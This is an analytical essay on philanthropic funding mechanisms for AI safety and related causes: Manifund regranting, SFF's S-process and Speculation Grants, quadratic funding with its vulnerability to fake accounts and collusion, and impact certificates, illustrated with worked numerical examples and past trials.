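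The larger problem is that receiving a grant isn't the same as having impact. Coefficient Giving's $160 million shows that informed people expect good work from Resolution, but most of the work it funds is still to come. A regrant's impact also depends on what would have happened without it. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 later in the same autumn, and Richardson (2025) wrote in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, on Manifund's own blog, that Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, says the regrant let the group start months earlier. That is a real benefit, but much smaller than a quarter of everything Timaeus went on to do.

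Manifund (2026) used the claim while raising money for its next program, and it chose Timaeus as its example after seeing which of its hundreds of grants had done best. Counting the best grant is fair if a few successes account for most of the value, but one success isn't enough to tell whether the regrantors were skilled or lucky, especially when funding in the field was growing so quickly that some early grant was likely to look spectacular.

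Manifund has also been unusually willing to discuss grants it liked less. Richardson named three that seemed a poor fit for regranting:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that already had large funders, for a new test of AI models. The details were confidential, and Richardson worried that it might speed up AI development.
- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. A donor who wanted to support his own work could have given to the centre directly.
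- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy organisation that Richardson thought might be growing too fast for its leaders' experience.

Together these grants came to $550,000, about a sixth of everything Manifund had regranted before its 2025 cycle. None is a proven failure. Hendrycks objected that it was too early to judge his, and Gleave still supported SaferAI, partly because it couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. But the Epoch grant shows that light screening does little to counter the unilateralist's curse, because if a regrantor and a critic disagree about whether a project is harmful and the platform defers to the regrantor, the project is funded.

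### Part-time or full-time

Manifund describes regrantors as part-time program officers who keep their day jobs, hear about projects through their work, and don't need to work within a foundation. It argues mainly that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed, while a professional who has already funded the obvious ones has to search harder for more.

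Becker's first year fits this only partly. He had $50,000 and expected his large professional network to be his advantage, but only one of his eight grants came from asking it for recommendations, and only one, Long's, came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He suspected that nobody brings an idea for a new organisation to someone with $50,000. He was more useful in getting people to ask for money, which three of his eight grantees did because of him. Publishing his reasons also made him think harder, because he didn't want to look foolish in front of his peers.

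He worried about growth because a regrantor sees few projects, so the first grants look unusually good and later ones get worse quickly. That is a reason to give many people small budgets. It also counts against Manifund's practice of topping up the budgets of regrantors who have started well, because their best ideas may already be funded.

The best reply to Manifund is that professionals aren't running out of good grants. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. That is as much as 300 regrantors with $100,000 each, and almost six times what Manifund's regrantors have given since 2023. It also says that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year. A grantmaker's last $100,000 may therefore be about as well spent as the first,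 because grantmakers run out of time before they run out of good projects.

One reader, who has sometimes served as an SFF recommender, found this hard to reconcile with the S-process, in which SFF hires people for a month or two and they move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The reader argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if that works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't. The author answered that Coefficient Giving is happy to fund many of SFF's grantees too, but has information about some of the others that makes them look worse. The author also wondered whether recommenders would have made the same choices with more time. Most of the new staff's time would go into deciding which organisations ought to exist and finding founders for them, while SFF makes nearly all its grants in response to applications.

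The point about founders is convincing, since neither a six-month round nor a $50,000 budget gives anyone much chance to build an organisation from nothing. Outsiders can't check the point about private knowledge. If it is true, Coefficient Giving could improve SFF's decisions by sharing what it knows, as another reader suggested.

Some experienced grantmakers doubt that the field needs more hours from professional grantmakers. Caleb Parikh led the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made more than 820 mostly small grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026. In the fund's *Closing the LTFF*, he accepts that dedicated staff are better at processing many small applications. But he thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views about a field, so the fund relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it supported. EA Funds has replaced the LTFF with a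 fund run by a full-time team, which it expects to respond faster and to learn from seeing thousands of applications. Giving What We Can says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it is too early to tell what the change will mean, and plans an evaluation for early 2027.

Until someone compares results, Manifund's argument is most believable for small grants, which are most of what it makes. Long's five weeks would hardly have justified a three-month investigation. The argument is much weaker for spending $1 billion a year.

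### When two people fund the same favourite

Regrantors who work separately can also pay for the same thing. In the earlier example, A and B have $200,000 each and both like X, while only A likes Y and only B likes Z. With the same curves, the money could go out in several ways:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-process: A and B take turns | $197,000 | $47,000 | $156,000 |
| Regrantors who can't see each other's grants | $296,000 | $22,000 | $82,000 |
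| A grants first and B sees it | $178,000 | $22,000 | $200,000 |
| B grants first and A sees it | $230,000 | $88,000 | $82,000 |
| A as the only program officer, with $400,000 | $267,000 | $133,000 | $0 |

When neither can see the other's grants, A gives X $178,000 and B gives it $118,000. B thinks X can't use more than $200,000, so in B's view almost $100,000 does no good. A would also have preferred to give X less, because the last dollar to X is worth 2.6 to A, while the next dollar to Y would be worth 5.6. The S-process avoids this by counting each person's grants to X on both people's curves. The S-process grants are worth 18% more than the uncoordinated ones by B's curves, but about an eighth less by A's, because B's money has moved from X to something A doesn't value.

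A sole program officer can't duplicate anyone's grants. But if that officer is A, Z gets nothing unless B can change A's mind or the foundation also employs B.

Publishing grants solves part of the problem. If A goes first, B can see that X is nearly fully funded and give everything to Z. But each would rather go second. If the first to give doesn't plan for the other's response, A's preferred projects do 38% better by A's curves when A waits for B to pay for part of X, and B gains 24% by waiting for A. Under the S-process, the software takes the turns for them, so neither can gain by waiting.

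Manifund co-founder Austin Chen described this kind of waiting among its regrantors in a note to Richardson's post. He recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, in which everyone thought both were obviously good but nobody was sure whose budget the money should come from.

When a regrantor publishes reasons for a grant, other regrantors can also be drawn to fund the same project. According to Manifund, two other regrantors gave money to Timaeus after Evan Hubinger funded it and explained why. In February 2026, five regrantors together gave $365,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. They may all have been right that it needed the money. But a regrantor who reads a colleague's recommendation learns only that the project looks good and how much it has received, while the S-process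 also takes into account how much each recommender thinks the next dollar would achieve there.

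## Letting many donors or later results decide: quadratic funding and impact certificates

Funders choose their regrantors, program officers and S-process recommenders. Under quadratic funding, anyone who donates can influence how a funder's matching money is divided, because a formula allocates it based on how much each donor gave to each project. Impact certificates leave the first decision to investors, who pay for a project in the hope that a funder will buy the certificate from them after the project succeeds.

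### Why the number of donors counts

The formula comes from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. Take the square root of each gift, add up the roots and square the sum:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

If 100 people give $10 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to about 316, and the project gets the square of that sum, $100,000, of which $99,000 is matching. A project that gets the same $1,000 from one person receives no matching.

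The formula gives more to projects with many donors because people tend to leave shared benefits for others to pay for. Suppose each dollar spent on a park is worth five cents to each of 100 neighbours. The dollar does $5 of good, but nobody will spend a dollar to get five cents back. If the neighbours have each given $10 under the formula, one more dollar from any of them adds about $100 to the park's total. That $100 is worth $5 to the neighbour who gives the dollar, which is a reason to give it.

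In the general proof, *S* is the sum of the square roots of the donations. One more dollar from a donor who has already given *c* raises the project's total funding by about *S*/√*c* dollars, so a selfish donor stops giving when the project's next dollar is worth √*c*/*S* to them. These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so giving stops when the next dollar is worth $1 to all of them combined, which is the right place to stop.

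Quadratic funding works only if donors know what a project is worth to them, care only about that, decide independently, and are all different people. The benefit of extra money has to shrink as a project gets more of it. The funder also has to pay whatever match the formula produces, which no philanthropist can promise to do.

When the matches add up to more than the pool, Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, shrinks them all in the same proportion until they fit. Suppose one project has 100 gifts of $10 and another has ten gifts of $100. Both have raised $1,000, but the formula gives the first a match of $99,000 and the second only $9,000. With a pool of $54,000, the projects get half of those amounts, $49,500 and $4,500.

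A fixed pool also changes how donors should give. A reader of Manifund's announcement of its quadratic round gave an example with three donors who have $1 each. The first likes two projects equally, the second gives to one of those two, and the third gives to a project that the first considers useless. If the first donor splits the dollar evenly, the two projects that donor likes get 77% of the pool. If the first donor gives the whole dollar to the second donor's choice, their combined share rises to 80%.

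This is the opposite of the incentive in the S-process, where recommenders gain by leaving shared favourites to others. If A and B from the earlier example were the only donors in a quadratic round, X would be the only project with two supporters, so it would receive the whole matching pool and Z would receive only B's gift.

### Fake accounts, swaps and friends

Someone can turn $200 into $580 by posing as 20 people and giving $10 under each name, even if the funder pays only a tenth of the full match. Buterin and colleagues think quadratic funding can't get started without reliable identity checks. Gitcoin requires them, and in its October 2025 round it matched only gifts of more than $1, according to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*.

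Collusion between real people is harder to detect. Suppose two project leaders have $100 each. If each gives it all to their own project, neither project gets any matching. If each splits it evenly between the two projects, each project gets $200 under the full formula. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes a similar trade at Optimism, a blockchain network that used quadratic voting in its programme for rewarding finished work. Two voters who make this trade can each raise their influence by 41%. People may not think of such swaps as cheating. When Manifund announced its round, one reader had assumed they were basically fine.

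Big conspiracies are less stable. If 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project and split the proceeds equally, with the match again at a tenth, each has a reason to cheat. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000, while their share falls by only about $200.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that the quadratic funding formula gives a project too much money when its donors care about one another, because several donors count the same person's benefit. This happens even if no donor breaks the rules. With a fixed pool, the excess comes out of other projects. Weyl helped invent the formula, so the paper partly corrects his own work.

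Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds on Gitcoin, and six complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects. One said it came down to "how many people are able to recall your project's name", but thought that loud projects lose their support after a round or two if they don't deliver.

Gitcoin's replacement formula gives more weight to agreement between different groups of donors than to many donors from the same group. Managers used it, alone or mixed with the original formula, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction in late 2023. All eight interviewees thought it distributed money better. But half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, and one objected that it penalises donors who independently reach the same correct conclusion.

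### Two rounds, and whether this suits AI safety

In August 2024 an anonymous donor funded a $200,000 round for projects that serve the effective altruism community. According to Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*, half the money went to participants, who could each direct between $100 and $800 depending on how involved they had been. The other half was the matching pool. One person who came too late for a share wrote that the participants' half ran out within hours.

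The payments listed on Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page add up to about $99,000 in matching for 54 projects. Lightcone Infrastructure got $24,628, and the top four projects got 64% of the money. The median match was about $480. This split may have fairly reflected what donors valued, since Lightcone runs a forum that many of them read, but nobody seems to have checked whether the money went to better projects than a committee would have picked.

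Manifund suggested that people give according to how much they had benefited from a project, as the theory requires. But the participants were giving away money that wasn't their own, and they could give it only to projects on the list. Their choices therefore showed which projects they preferred, but not whether any project was worth its cost.

Gitcoin's round in October 2025 had real donors, but their gifts were small. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reports that 1,286 people gave $36,657, and their gifts determined how $300,000 in matching funds was divided. On average, each donated dollar directed about $8 in matching funds. In one of the round's two halves, according to Giveth, the platform that ran it, 328 people gave $6,918 and directed a matching pool of $100,000. No project could receive more than 15% of that pool.

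Donations had been $95,278 in the previous round. Gitcoin attributes the fall partly to a shorter list of projects. Although it is the platform best known for quadratic funding, Gitcoin no longer relies on that method alone, and it used five other funding methods alongside it in this round.

Quadratic funding is a poor fit for AI safety. If research prevents a catastrophe, nearly all the benefit goes to people who never donated, and the formula counts only the benefit to donors. Selfish donors would therefore give far too little, even with matching. Altruistic donors create the opposite error. If 100 of them each give according to what the research is worth to humanity, the formula counts the same benefit 100 times, so a project's funding depends on how many people have heard of it.

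Donors would also have to judge the research. S-process recommenders rely on familiar names too, as Zvi admits, but they can question an applicant and argue with a colleague who knows more. Someone giving $20 has little reason to put in that much effort. A few people will do it for pleasure. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* describes how a couple spent several date nights deciding where to send $600 and took notes on most of the projects. Quadratic funding makes more sense for meetups, shared offices and free software, because their users already know whether they are good.

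Quadratic funding does have one advantage over the S-process in dealing with harmful projects. Buterin and colleagues describe a version in which opponents can pay to reduce a project's funding. The square roots of their payments are subtracted from those of supporters' payments before the result is squared. If 100 people give $10 for a project and 20 give $10 against it, its total falls from $100,000 to $64,000. The sum needs a floor at zero, because squaring a negative sum would fund a project whose opposition outweighed its support. Supporters and opponents both pay in dollars, whereas S-process recommenders' numbers have no common unit. But Manifund leaned against allowing negative votes in its own round because it feared drama and extra complexity.

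### Selling the credit for a project

*What happened to impact markets?*, by one of Manifund's founders, traces impact certificates to proposals by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Vitalik Buterin, who also helped devise quadratic funding. A project sells shares to investors to pay for its work, as a start-up does. If the project succeeds, a funder may buy the shares as a reward. On Manifund's site, investors bid in an auction. An investor who pays $3,000 at a valuation of $6,000 gets half the shares.

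Suppose a project costs $50,000 and investors expect a funder to pay $200,000 for it if it works. An investor who thinks it has a 30% chance of working expects to get $60,000 back on average, so they pay for the project. An investor who thinks the chance is 20% expects only $40,000, so they don't invest. The funder can wait and judge the result, while investors risk their own money on their predictions.

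How much the funder should pay is less obvious. If a project needs $1 and produces $10 of value, an ordinary grant costs the funder $1. If the funder instead pays the full $10 for the certificate, the other $9 goes to the investors or the founder. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), proposed a different rule for a market that Manifund ran in 2024. As Manifund quotes it, a buyer who would have given a conference $20,000, and thought it had a 50% chance of going well, should pay $40,000 if it does go well. Investors then break even on average, unless they are better than the buyer at picking projects. The $200,000 price above would fit a buyer who had put the chance of success at 25%.

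But the rule fails where investors could be most useful. One reader asked about a project that costs $10 and has, in the funder's opinion, a 1% chance of producing $100 of value, so the funder would have refused it. If a better-informed investor pays for the project and it succeeds, the rule gives no sensible price, because there is no original grant to scale up.

### When the gamble could do harm

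A certificate's price can't fall below zero, so investors share in a project's success but not in the damage it does. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $200,000 of good or $500,000 of harm. If a funder pays the full value of good results, the certificate is worth $100,000 on average, even though the project does an average of $150,000 of net harm. If the project costs $50,000, an investor who cares only about money will fund it.

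Letting people bet against the project wouldn't help, because $100,000 is the correct price for the certificate. The buyer has to change what it rewards, for example by promising to pay only for projects that were good bets at the start, however well they turned out. Alexander's rule does this if the buyer follows it carefully, because the buyer would have given this project nothing at the start and so pays nothing afterwards. That takes discipline, since a gamble that has paid off tends to look safer than it was. Every buyer also has to do the same, because investors need only one who will pay for the lucky result, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse.

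The platform could also screen projects before listing them, but this brings back the judgement the market was supposed to replace. Or it could make investors put down a deposit that they lose if the project does harm. In this example, a deposit of more than $100,000 would make the investment unprofitable. But a deposit would also put off investors in risky projects that deserve support, and someone would still have to decide what counts as harm.

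### Manifund's trials

Manifund began as an attempt to make these markets work. After its first round, on forecasting projects, it had to wait six months for results. In the meantime it took up regranting, which became a much larger part of its work.

In its 2024 review, Manifund looked back on three more programs:

| | What happened |
|---|---|
| ACX Grants market | Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects |
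| Manifold Community Fund | 12 projects shared $16,000 in payouts |
| ChinaTalk essay competition | No investors took an interest in the essays |

It had struggled to interest investors and had not found a case "where certs led to better funding decisions". In the Community Fund, which supported projects connected with the prediction market Manifold, the best projects had received no money from investors at the start, so an ordinary prize would have worked just as well. Judging results was also tedious. The judges participated less each month, and their last evaluations came a month late. In a certificate market, investors have to evaluate projects first, and the buyer has to evaluate them again.

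The ACX market was the most serious trial, but its conditions were poor. Alexander had already chosen 33 projects for $1.35 million in direct grants, so the market got the ones he had passed over. He explained on Astral Codex Ten that, for legal reasons, investors could only donate their winnings to charity. Many also found the auction confusing. When interest was weak, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. They helped allocate about $17,000, nearly all of it from one donor.

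SFF was one of five possible buyers, along with the next round of ACX Grants and three funds run by EA Funds. Manifund first wrote that the buyers had "expressed interest" and later that they had agreed to take part. The buyers were supposed to reward successful projects in 2025. Neither SFF nor Manifund seems to have published the outcome, so it isn't clear whether SFF bought anything.

These trials are better evidence about tiny markets than about certificates in general. Investors had little reason to study a project closely, because they had to guess which of five funders might pay and how much, and they could never keep the profit. A buyer who firmly committed $10 million might attract very different participants, but no one has done that, and enthusiasm has faded. In 2026 the Manifund founder proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference where Christiano was speaking,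 and nobody signed up.

The founder still believes in the idea but concedes in *What happened to impact markets?* that proving it through small tests "didn't pan out". The post suggests that charitable founders could start companies instead of using a new kind of certificate. Small funders would buy ordinary shares, and large ones would pay the company for good work. Manifund plans to start again with demonstrations that use pretend money.

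### Speculation Grants as a half-way case

SFF's Speculation Grants already come close to a certificate market, since a later judgement decides how much a speculator gets back. The Survival and Flourishing Fund even calls some of the records "impact certificates". The main differences from the other methods are these:

| | Who judges the project | When it gets money | Who bears the loss if it fails |
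|---|---|---|---|
| S-process | Recommenders chosen for the round | After six to eight months | Tallinn |
| Speculation Grants | One speculator, then the recommenders | Usually within a month of approval | Tallinn, though the speculator may lose budget |
| Quadratic funding | Everyone who donates | About a month after a Gitcoin round opens | Mostly whoever supplies the matching pool |
| Impact certificates | Investors, then the buyer | When investors pay, before the work | The investors |

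The 24 volunteers in the ACX market were in almost the same position as SFF's speculators. They were using a donor's money, and success would only have given them more to give away. An investor with private money has more to lose and so more reason to be careful. But there are few such investors, and Tallinn can let a speculator act without any of them agreeing.

The founders' incentives differ too. A founder who keeps half the shares in their project receives half the price if a funder buys all the shares. But when Alice's $50,000 grant to the Beta Institute adds $99,000 to her budget, the institute gets none of that increase.

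Speculation Grants differ most from impact certificates in what the later judges know. A certificate's buyer waits until the work is done, but SFF's recommenders may see a project only a few months after the speculator did, often before it has produced much. The speculator is therefore mostly predicting other people's opinions, which makes Speculation Grants a poor test of who can spot future successes. Judging early does give some protection against the harmful gamble, because the recommenders have to value the project before anyone knows whether it turned out well. If they see the danger, they enter zero and Alice loses the $50,000 from her budget, just as she would for a useless grant.
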